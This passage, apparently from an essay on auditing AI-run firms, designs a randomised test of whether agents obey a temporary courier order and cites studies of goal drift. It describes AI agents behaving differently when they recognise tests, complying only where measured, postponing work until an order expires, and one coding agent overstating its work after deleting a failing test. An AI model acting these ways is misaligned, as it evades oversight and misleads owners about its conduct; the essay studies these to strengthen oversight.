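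Newer models do better, but their results still vary. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put five recent models in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with customer demand based on real sales records. Each model had three runs, and all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program, with average final assets of 309,000 yuan against the program's 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Runs of the same model could also end very differently. Although every run began in the same simulated world, the standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was 46% of their average.

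One *AutoVend* run shows why an order needs watching for more than a day or two. On day 163, the agent made four requests to send out more units of a product than its warehouse held, saw the error and corrected them. On day 168, it made the same four requests and corrected them the same way.

### Experiments that change the goal

The closest thing to a temporary order comes from simulated share trading. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage an investment fund whose standing goal was to minimise emissions. The researchers told the agents to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, then return to the standing goal and sell their high-emission shares. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

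The longer the temporary phase lasted, the less completely the agents returned to their original goal. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely strayed after 64. Agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they failed to buy the right new ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases were almost entirely correct when nothing pushed it to stray, but it kept more of its old shares as the temporary phase grew longer.

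Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models from 2025 in this environment. In one experiment, they let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instructions to demand low emissions, without a message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though the version of Claude that reasons before acting mostly succeeded. In another experiment, newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running. Most identified the current goal and put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

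These models are no longer current, so their failure rates are weak evidence about a firm set up today. The pattern still suggests that a firm can obey in every new decision while leaving old arrangements in place. Someone planning a probe order would miss those arrangements by measuring only new decisions.

### When obedience is the outcome

A test of obedience cannot assume full compliance, as Bojinov and colleagues do, because the owners control only the order. The outcome is whether the firm carries it out.

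The owners have to compare all the cities that received the order with all those that did not, whether or not the firm followed it in each city. If they exclude a city because "the order never took effect there", they discard evidence of the failure they are looking for.

In a price test, a firm discards data from the first part of each block because the old policy still affects the results, an effect called carryover. A test of obedience keeps that data because it shows how quickly the firm takes up the order. Data from after the order expires shows how fully the firm stops following it. Liu and Zhong check for lasting carryover by testing whether an earlier assignment still affects later outcomes. The same check, applied to the weeks after an order expires, tests whether the firm has returned to its earlier behavior.

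Some carryover still makes the results harder to interpret, however. A firm that hires extra couriers to comply with an order may still have them a week after the order ends, so its conduct may differ from normal even though its agents have stopped following the rule.

### The courier order

Suppose an AI-run delivery firm operates in eight cities. By default, it has couriers carry more than one delivery on 40% of trips. Its owners order it to limit couriers in four of the cities to one delivery per trip for two weeks. The order doesn't apply to the other four cities, which are held out for comparison. An outside auditor counts a trip as a multi-delivery trip if the courier collects a second delivery before dropping off the first.

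Compliance is the share of the required change that the firm makes:

compliance = (expected share − observed share) / (expected share − required share).

The expected share is the percentage of trips that would have been multi-order without the temporary order, and the required share is zero. If the expected share is 40% and the actual share is 10%, compliance is (40 − 10)/(40 − 0), or 75%.

The owners can't observe the expected share, so they estimate it by taking the city's own share before the order and adding the average change in the held-out cities since then. The adjustment matters when conditions change. If demand drops during the test and the share of multi-order trips in the held-out cities falls from 40% to 30%, the same 10% in the ordered cities amounts to compliance of only 67%.

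Three further measures describe how the firm responds:

- Delay is the time from the start of the order to the first of three successive days on which compliance is at least 80%.
- Spread is the gap between the highest and lowest compliance among the ordered cities.
- Reversion is the share of the change that the firm undoes after the order expires, or (share after expiry − share during the order)/(expected share − share during the order).

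The table's first three columns of figures show the share of trips with more than one order, each measured over a full week. The results are invented, and the averages are calculated from average shares.

| City | Before | During the order | After expiry | Compliance | Delay | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 1 day | 100% |
| B | 30% | 3% | 30% | 90% | 1 day | 100% |
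| C | 40% | 6% | 16% | 85% | 4 days | 29% |
| D | 40% | 26% | 40% | 35% | not reached | 100% |
| Average of A to D | 40% | 10% | 34% | 75% | – | 80% |
| Average of held-out cities | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | – | – |

Three of the four cities largely obeyed and City D largely did not, so the average compliance of 75% describes none of them. Compliance varied by 55 points across the cities, and the average without City D would be 88%.

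City D's multi-order trips might be the equivalent of the unsold shares. If its agents apply the new rule when they plan a route but leave last month's regular lunchtime routes running, the remaining multi-order trips will come from the same restaurants at the same hours as before. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) uses a similar idea, which it calls staleness. When an agent fails after a user has changed a request, the researchers check whether its answer would have been right under the old request. This distinguishes an agent still working on the old request from one that is bad at the task. The auditor could compare City D's remaining multi-order trips with its old timetable in the same way.

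In City C, most of the change remained after the order expired. One possible cause is what *LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) calls "temporary overwrite", in which an agent saves a temporary instruction in the same memory as its permanent facts and keeps following it. Spare couriers hired during the order could also be the cause. The owners could tell these causes apart by reading the agents' stored notes, or by checking whether couriers in City C now spend more time waiting for work.

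The average delay leaves out any city that never complies, so it can make a firm look more responsive than it is. *Beyond Oracle Communication* measures reaction time only among agents that succeed, and therefore reports success after a change as a separate figure. In the courier example, the average delay is two days among the cities that reached 80%, but this excludes City D, which never did.

The owners can also divide the delay into stages. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents whose users change their goals mid-conversation, counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. The delivery firm's owners could similarly record when the agents reply to the order, when they first change the dispatch settings, and when compliance first reaches 80% for a day. These times would distinguish a firm that replies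 within a minute but changes no settings until Thursday from one that changes its settings at once but whose couriers don't hear of the change for days.

### City by city or everywhere at once

If the owners assign the order city by city, one block across eight cities allows as many possible assignments as eight blocks in one city. Choosing exactly four of the eight cities at random gives 70 possible assignments. In the example, multi-order trips fell by at least 14 points in every city that received the order. If they changed by no more than four points in each held-out city, no other choice of four cities would show as large a drop, so the p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014, after one two-week block.

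If an order applies to the whole firm, the owners can only compare periods when it is in force with periods when it is not. Each block then provides one random assignment instead of eight. By the counting rule given earlier, the owners would need eight blocks, with the order in force in four of them, to reach the same 0.014.

| | Order in four of eight cities | Order to the whole firm |
|---|---|---|
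| Random assignment | Four cities drawn from eight | Four blocks drawn from eight |
| Two-week blocks needed for p = 0.014 | 1 | 8 |
| City-days under the order | 56 | 448 |
| Comparison | Other cities in the same weeks | The same cities in other weeks |

The firm-wide version takes 16 weeks instead of two and puts eight times as many city-days under the order. It is also more exposed to coincidences such as a holiday or a rival's promotion.

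But the city-by-city version depends on the firm keeping its cities separate, and a firm run by one group of agents may not. Suppose the agents apply part of the rule everywhere, so that multi-order trips in the held-out cities fall to 20%. Measured compliance is then (20 − 10)/20, or 50%, even though the ordered cities made the same change as before. Measured compliance can also be too high. If the firm takes couriers' pay budgets from the held-out cities to fund extra trips in the ordered ones, and this pushes multi-order trips in the held-out cities up to 45%, measured compliance rises to 78%. The owners should therefore report how far the held-out cities moved from their own earlier level. If they all move sharply on the day the order begins, the order is the most likely reason.

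The low p-value is strong evidence only that the order changed the firm's conduct in those two weeks. If one central agent decides whether to obey, obedience in all four cities reflects a single decision, and only further orders on other occasions can show whether the firm would make it again. A firm-wide test with four separate order periods provides those occasions. Owners could sensibly start with the cheap city-by-city test and give a firm-wide order later, especially if the orders that matter most to them would apply to the whole firm.

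### A six-week timetable

The full test runs the firm without the order, then with it, then without it again. *LongBusBench* (2026) uses this design to test agents that control buses. Conditions on a route stay normal for one hour, change for four, then return to normal for three, and nobody tells the agents when the change will come. An agent that had live information but an outdated recommendation produced waits 22.8% longer than a system that learned from the new conditions, and it did worse on all 16 routes. The experiment changed the traffic rather than the agents' orders, but it shows why a test should cover the return to normal as well as the change.

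| Days | Four ordered cities | Four held-out cities | What the owners and the auditor do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | No order | No order | The auditor measures normal conduct. On day 14, the owners fix the thresholds and draw the cities. |
| 15–21 | Order in force | No order | The auditor records the share of multi-order trips each day to measure delay. |
| 22–28 | Order in force | No order | The auditor measures compliance and spread. The order expires at the end of day 28. |
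| 29–35 | No order | No order | The auditor records how quickly conduct returns to normal. |
| 36–42 | No order | No order | The auditor measures reversion. |
| 43 | No order | No order | The owners correct any city still following the order, then open the results. |

The order lasts two weeks because the owners don't yet know how long the firm takes to change course. The first week gives the firm time to adjust, and the owners measure its behavior over the second, so each weekday counts once. Measuring in the second week also catches a relapse like Claudius's return to discount codes, which a check on the second day would have missed.

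The simplest order states its own end date. The experimenter can then see whether the firm stops following the order on that date without a reminder, which tests memory as well as obedience. Agents sometimes get dates wrong. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a simulation of an online shop, one agent decided on day 282 that the business would close on day 285 and stopped filling vacant places in its catalogue, although 83 days remained. It corrected the error only after day 285 had passed.

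The owners could instead withhold the end date and withdraw the order by message. This prevents the firm from easing off as the end approaches, but the withdrawal is then a second order, which the firm may follow without having kept track of an end date. If the end date is stated, the auditor should check whether multi-order trips increase in the last few days. In either case, the owners need a backstop, such as the correction on day 43, so that a failure to revert doesn't continue indefinitely.

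The owners can rehearse the order's expiry before trying it on a live firm. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) gives an agent notes about a scheduled event, then moves a virtual clock to 15 days or one day before the event, or 30 or 120 days after it. They could similarly give a copy of their dispatch agent the courier order, move its clock past day 28 and see which rule the agent applies.

**Records.** The firm's own dashboard is poor evidence, because the agents under test may produce it. In the delivery example, restaurants could scan each order when a courier collects it, and customers could enter a code on delivery. If both records go straight to the auditor, they show which orders a courier was carrying at any moment. The auditor can check them by having people follow a random sample of trips. A sample of 200 trips in a city would estimate a true share of 10% to within about four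 percentage points.

The owners should also ask the firm's agents what rule they are following and record the answer, without counting it in the compliance figure. Arike and colleagues found that models which had drifted from their goal often reported the drift when asked, and that the models' stated goals matched their conduct fairly well. But Menon and colleagues found models that stated the right goal without fully acting on it.

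The refunds and store credits at Anthropic's shop show why a test should also measure close substitutes for whatever the order forbids. A delivery firm told not to pair orders could have a courier drop one off, then walk back to the restaurant next door and collect another that had been waiting for him. It could also pass its paired orders to an outside courier company. The first may be within the rule and the second probably isn't, so the owners should decide both cases before the test begins and have the auditor count them.

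The owners should also count completed deliveries, since a city that stops delivering has no multi-order trips and would score 100% for compliance. The *Vending-Bench* agent that declared its business closed shows that this can happen by accident. Limiting each trip to one order also means making more trips. If each multi-order trip carries two orders, 100 ordinary trips deliver 140 orders, so full compliance requires 40 more trips. For four cities with 500 trips a day each, that comes to 11,200 extra trips in two weeks, which the owners have to budget for.

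The owners give the auditor their pass and fail marks on day 14, before they draw the cities. They leave a gap between the two marks so that a result that falls between them leads to another test instead of a dispute over rounding.

| Measure | Pass | Fail | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 80% or more | Below 50% | 75%, between the marks |
| Lowest compliance in a city | 70% or more | Below 50% | 35%, fail |
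| Longest delay in a city | 3 days or less | More than 7 days | Not reached in City D, fail |
| Average reversion | 90% or more | Below 60% | 80%, between the marks |
| Lowest reversion in a city | 80% or more | Below 50% | 29%, fail |
| Completed deliveries, compared with the expected number | 90% or more | Below 75% | 94%, pass |

A firm must meet the mark on every measure to pass, so this one fails. Owners set these marks by judgement rather than statistics. An owner who might one day need to stop a dangerous practice within hours, for example, would set the limit on delay far below three days.

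The main uncertainty in each result is what would have happened without the order. The observed 10% is nearly exact because it is based on thousands of trips. Suppose a city's share of multi-order trips normally moves by about five points from one measured week to another (one standard deviation). For the four ordered cities together, the expected share without the order could then plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%, which puts compliance between 70% and 79%. For City D alone, the compliance range is wider, from about 10% to 49%, but all of it is below the fail mark.

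By the same calculation, the average reversion is less certain than City C's failure. After the order expired, the ordered cities averaged six points below the held-out ones, a gap that could fairly easily arise by chance. City C was 24 points below its expected share, more than four standard errors.

### Why obedience takes fewer blocks than profit

At 75% compliance, the share of multi-order trips falls by 30 percentage points. Its standard deviation is normally five points, so this is a change of six standard deviations. Profit normally has a standard deviation of 5%, so a 1% change in profit is a fifth of a standard deviation. The change in trips is therefore 30 times as large as the change in profit, measured in standard deviations. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the profit test needs 900 times as many blocks.

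| What the owners want to detect | Change | Normal variation | City-blocks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% compliance | 40 points | 5 points | 0.2 |
| 75% compliance | 30 points | 5 points | 0.4 |
| 25% compliance | 10 points | 5 points | 3.9 |
| A change in profit | 1% | 5% | 392 |

Where the figure is below one, the counting rule sets the minimum instead. With four cities on each side, one block is enough to detect even 25% compliance about 80% of the time. Detecting the change in profit with the same eight cities and two-week blocks would take 98 blocks, or nearly four years, even with no recovery time between them.

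A real business may vary more than this. In the sales records behind *AutoVend*, a vending machine sold about 12 items a day. The variation that Shi and colleagues report implies a standard deviation for one machine's daily sales of about two thirds of the average, after removing weekday patterns. If the machines vary independently, the total for 20 of them has a standard deviation of about 15% of its average. An owner who switched a policy for the whole network by a daily coin flip would then need about 7,000 days, or 19 years, to detect a 1% change in sales reliably.

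Conduct can be observed on the day it happens, but profit is noisy and slow to respond. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulation in which an agent runs a company, revenue arrives on billing cycles, and mistakes surface later as customers leave and the firm's reputation suffers. A two-week order could do real damage to profit that wouldn't appear in the accounts until after day 42.

This advantage depends on the order the owners choose. Testing an instruction to cut multi-order trips from 40% to 39% would require 392 city-blocks on each side, the same as the profit test, because the change would be small compared with ordinary variation. A good probe order therefore requires a large change in something outsiders can count, and one the firm would rarely make on its own.

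## What a passed or failed test shows about an AI-run firm

Suppose the delivery firm takes the courier test again and passes on every measure. Its owners would like to conclude that it would also follow an order with no end date. The argument runs like this:

1. Chance decided which cities received the order.
2. The auditor measured conduct independently of the firm's own reports.
3. The firm would have acted the same way if it had not suspected a test.
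4. The firm would act the same way under a lasting order as under a two-week one.
5. Therefore, the firm would follow a lasting order of this kind.

With random assignment and independent records, both of which careful design can secure, the owners can show that the order changed the firm's conduct during those two weeks. The premises about whether the firm suspected a test and how long the change would last are harder to defend, because they concern what the firm would do in circumstances the owners did not observe.

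An invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose the owners think there is a 70% chance that the firm follows all orders of this kind, a 20% chance that it follows only short ones and a 10% chance that it largely ignores them. The second column of figures gives each kind of firm's chance of passing, and Bayes' rule gives the last two columns.

| Kind of firm | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a fail |
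|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all such orders | 70% | 90% | 77% | 38% |
| Follows only short ones | 20% | 90% | 22% | 11% |
| Largely ignores them | 10% | 5% | 1% | 51% |

A pass nearly rules out a firm that ignores orders. But it slightly raises the chance that the firm follows only short orders, from 20% to 22%, because such a firm passes as often as a fully obedient one. Adding more cities to the test would not help tell these two kinds of firm apart.

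### Did the order cause the change?

Random assignment doesn't separate the effect of the order from the effects of anything that comes with it. If the auditor's staff follow couriers only in the cities that receive the order, conduct there may change because someone is watching. The auditor should therefore treat all eight cities alike, and the owners could send the held-out cities a routine message on the day the order goes out. The order is then the main difference between the two groups.

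Outside records can be good enough even though they are often cruder than the firm's own, as Zou (2021) shows in *Unwatched Pollution*. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, on dates it publishes a year ahead. Zou checked these sites against 13 years of satellite data. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured the whole column of air above a ten-kilometre square, while the ground monitors sampled the air at one point, usually for 24 hours. The satellite data still showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days.

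That comparison works because nothing should make the satellite's errors follow a six-day cycle. Similarly, restaurant scans can miss some courier trips and still show a change in conduct, as long as the order doesn't affect which trips they miss.

### A manager that plans ahead

An AI agent that runs a whole firm can plan for the end of an order, and it controls most of the conduct the auditor measures. Its response may also influence which orders the owners give next. By contrast, a cow in a feeding trial doesn't know that her old diet will return in three weeks. People in a city may expect a price to change, but each of them controls only a tiny part of the result.

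Even people with little control can badly distort a test. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) analyses customers who expect a discount and wait for it. Suppose a shop randomly charges $20 or $19 each day, with equal odds, and 100 new customers arrive daily. If the price were permanent, 50 of them would buy at $20 and 60 at $19, so the true effect of the lower price is 10 extra sales a day.

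During the test, a customer who arrives on a $20 day may wait for a $19 day. If each day's wait halves the value of the purchase to her, she buys at once only if the item is worth at least $20.50 to her. With demand falling by 10 customers per dollar, only 45 buy on a $20 day, and another 15 wait for the next $19 day. Sales then average 45 on full-price days and 75 on discount days, so the test shows a gain of 30, three times the true figure.

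The shop could count only customers who buy on the day they arrive, but it would still find a gain of 15. In general, for small discounts, this count overstates the response to the price by a factor of

1 + q × γ/(1 − γ),

where q is the chance of a discount and γ is the customers' patience (here, both are one half). Running the test for longer doesn't help. Wu and colleagues prove that two prices can't reveal the true response when the shop doesn't know how patient its customers are. Patient customers who care little about price can produce the same sales as impatient ones who care a lot.

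A third price solves the problem in their model. If the shop charges $20 half the time, and $19 and $18 a quarter of the time each, then 42.5, 57.5 and 70 customers buy on arrival at those respective prices. The first dollar off adds 15 sales and the second adds 12.5. Waiting inflates the first gain by twice as much as the second, so subtracting the difference between the gains, 2.5, from the second leaves the true figure of 10. This correction relies on a model of how customers value waiting, and the owners of an AI-run firm have no comparable model of its agents. Liu and Zhong's statistical test for anticipation would rarely help them either, because one firm provides so few blocks.

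A firm's agents can also plan around an order's expiry. If the last three temporary orders each lasted two weeks, the agents can expect the next one to expire on day 14, even if it states no date, and put off work until then. Suppose the owners tell a firm to stop buying from one supplier for two weeks. Purchases fall from 100 crates a week to 20, which counts as 80% compliance, then rise to 180 a week for the two weeks after the order expires. Over the four weeks the firm buys 400 crates, as many as it would have bought without the order. Postponing purchases may be sensible management, and the order may not have forbidden it, but an auditor who stops counting on day 14 will miss the later increase.

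Agents might also comply mainly where someone measures. In Zou's data, the pollution gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and did not appear around sites that measured every day. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. Unlike the firm with the crates, polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without polluting more on other days to make up for it.

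Laboratory reports from 2025 and 2026 found that AI models often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a case where behaviour improved, while *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies cases where it got worse. If the models running a firm recognise a test, the firm could therefore look more or less obedient than it is.

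A test can still be informative if the firm's agents know that the owners sometimes give probe orders, as long as the agents can't tell which orders those are or would act the same way if they could. The owners can make probe orders harder to recognize, but they can't directly observe whether the agents would act the same way if they recognized one.

### Short orders and lasting ones

If an order costs the firm $200 a day, obeying it costs $2,800 over two weeks and $73,000 over a year. Agents that pursue profit therefore have 26 times as much to gain from getting round a year-long order as a two-week one. The pollution gap was widest when the most was at stake, which is some reason to expect a firm to behave the same way. Wu and colleagues connect their result to the Lucas critique, a warning from macroeconomics that patterns of behaviour observed under one policy generally change when the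 policy does.

Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects in commercial experiments usually have the same sign. But they also warned that after a radical change to an existing product, a metric's early value can be a poor guide to its later value, and the orders that matter most to owners may well be radical. Agents given an order with an end date also know when the test will end, which users in an ordinary A/B test seldom do. The workshop's evidence therefore gives more support for predicting long-run behavior from a test of a routine order with no stated end than from a test of a radical one that expires on day 14.

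A short order can also make a firm look less capable of obeying than it is, or lead it to comply differently than it would with a permanent order. Suppose the delivery firm can handle the extra trips either by paying an outside company $1,500 a day or by recruiting couriers for a one-time cost of $30,000. The outside company is cheaper for two weeks, at $21,000, but it would cost $547,500 for a year, so the firm should recruit if the order will last that long. If the outside company has no couriers to spare, the firm may fail the two-week test even though it would have recruited couriers to comply with a permanent order.

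The owners can test whether an order's stated length affects compliance by randomly assigning cities similar orders for one, four or twelve weeks, then comparing only the first week of each. If compliance in that week is 90%, 88% and 60% respectively, the firm is responding to the length of the order. Three similar figures would suggest that length doesn't affect compliance for orders of up to twelve weeks, though the firm might still treat a permanent order differently.

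### What the remedies leave unsolved

**Random timing.** The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when sites on a one-in-three-day schedule were not monitoring. It recommended restricting who receives the schedule, and the EPA agreed. The inspectors noted that their data did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

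Owners can also let chance decide when an order ends. If it has a 1-in-14 chance of ending each day, the expected time remaining is always 14 days, so the agents can't tell when the end is near and ease off. But about one order in five would end within three days, before the auditor could measure much. The owners could guarantee two weeks and randomise only after that, though the agents could then predict that the order would last at least that long.

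Random timing keeps the firm from knowing when an order will end, but the firm can still tell that it probably will. In the same way, the shop's customers waited for the discount even though they never knew the next day's price.

**Orders that resemble ordinary business.** In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with one AI model and had a newer model write the next reply. The newer model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Even so, the method underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate after release was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real computing environments.

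An owner could likewise send probe orders through the usual channel, in the usual wording, and ask for changes the firm might plausibly need. This conflicts with the earlier advice to pick a large, unusual change, which is likely to stand out. A routine change, such as cutting multi-order trips from 40% to 35%, attracts less attention but needs 16 city-blocks on each side, by the earlier sample-size formula.

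The satellite could reveal the pollution gap because the people on the ground didn't control it. An outside record like this is most useful if it runs continuously, because then no days go unwatched. In the early 1990s, daily particle monitoring cost the EPA about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Running a delivery firm's scans all year should cost little more, and an auditor's arrival would then no longer signal a test.

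A disagreement between two records is also a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish why they differ or which one is wrong. For example, *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) reports that Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found significant differences between readings from local governments' stations and those from US embassies and consulates.

Gaps in a record matter too. The EPA's inspectors found that pollution was about 4% higher when daily sites were offline, and warned that local agencies could switch monitors off on days they expected to be bad. In the courier test, suppose 5% of trips have no scan and 4% of the rest carry more than one order. If every unscanned trip also carried more than one, the true share would be 8.8%. The auditor should report both the 4% and the 8.8%.

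The owners can tell the firm that they will review each order after two weeks, then randomly choose some of the orders to make permanent. Suppose postponing work saves the firm $1,000 if the order ends but costs it $3,000 if the order stays. Postponing then saves money on average only if fewer than a quarter of the orders become permanent.

This method also lets the owners see directly whether the firm follows a lasting order, provided the auditor keeps measuring after the decision. But the evidence builds up slowly. If a firm follows five lasting orders out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After 20 out of 20, the upper limit is 14%. Both figures assume that the orders are alike and the firm decides separately about each. The owners can also only test lasting orders they are willing to leave in place. They can't permanently close a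 profitable business just to find out whether its agents would obey.

### When an obedient firm fails

In the invented example at the start of this section, a failed test still leaves a 38% chance that the firm follows all orders of this kind, because an obedient firm fails 10% of the time for reasons such as an unclear order, a slow supplier, a legal duty or a sound objection. If better preparation cut that failure rate to 2% for both kinds of firm that follow short orders, the 38% chance would fall to 12%.

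An order can be unclear even when it looks simple. "One delivery per trip" may or may not allow a courier to carry two customers' meals to the same office building. If 6% of trips are like this and the agents think the rule allows them, the share of multi-order trips can't fall below 6%, and compliance can't exceed 85%. Before the test, the owners could ask several people to apply the order to 20 sample trips. Wherever the answers differ, the owners could rewrite the order.

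A firm that acts promptly on an order can still look slow if its supplier is slow. If the agents ask for more couriers on the first day and the outside company requires ten days' notice, conduct won't change until day 11. Dividing the delay into stages, as in the courier test, would show that the supplier caused it.

A legal duty can prevent a firm from fully following an order. If the extra trips would push couriers past the legal limit on working hours, the firm should stop at the limit. A test that scores only multi-order trips would fail this firm and pass one that broke the law. The owners should have a lawyer review the order first and treat any remaining legal limit as part of the required result.

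Sometimes the firm will be right to object. Its agents might reply on the first day that single deliveries would make a hospital's meals two hours late, and ask for an exception. Most owners would want to hear this, so they need to decide beforehand where agents should send objections, who will answer them, and whether the firm must obey in the meantime. An objection deserves more weight if the agents raise it before the deadline and an outsider can check the facts. An objection raised only after the auditor has found a failure may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence that the agents meant to follow the order.

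### Reading the pattern of results

A firm's reports can differ from its conduct for ordinary reasons. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. Severe overstatement of this kind appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. At the higher rate, a firm with 50 such sessions a day would receive nearly one badly misleading report a day. An agent may also report a change in good faith after changing a setting, without knowing that the couriers' app failed to load it.

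The table lists explanations for five patterns of results, with a check that would help to tell them apart.

| Result | Rival explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and full | The firm follows orders; it follows only short ones; it has postponed the work or moved it where nobody counts | Add up conduct over the order and the weeks after it, then give a similar order with a longer stated length |
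| Slow | Suppliers or staff need notice; the agents give the order low priority; they are waiting for it to expire | Compare the date of the agents' first action with the date conduct changed |
| Partial | The order is unclear; the law limits compliance; old arrangements are still running; the agents comply only where someone measures | Look for what the remaining breaches have in common, then add a second outside record |
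| Reported but not done | An instruction failed to reach the couriers; the agents overstated their success; the auditor's record is wrong | Follow ten reported changes from the agents' instruction to the couriers' trips |
| Not reversed | The agents missed the end date; extra staff are still employed; software has learned from the temporary policy, as in Luo and colleagues' sleep campaign; the firm prefers the new way | Send an explicit withdrawal and see whether conduct returns |

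Slow and partial compliance can produce the same weekly average. City D's compliance could have stayed at about 35% every day, which would point to old routes or an unclear rule. It might instead have risen from 5% to 65% over the week, which would mean the city was still adjusting when the order expired. Daily figures would show which happened. If compliance was rising, the owners should repeat the test with a longer order before they conclude that City D disobeyed.
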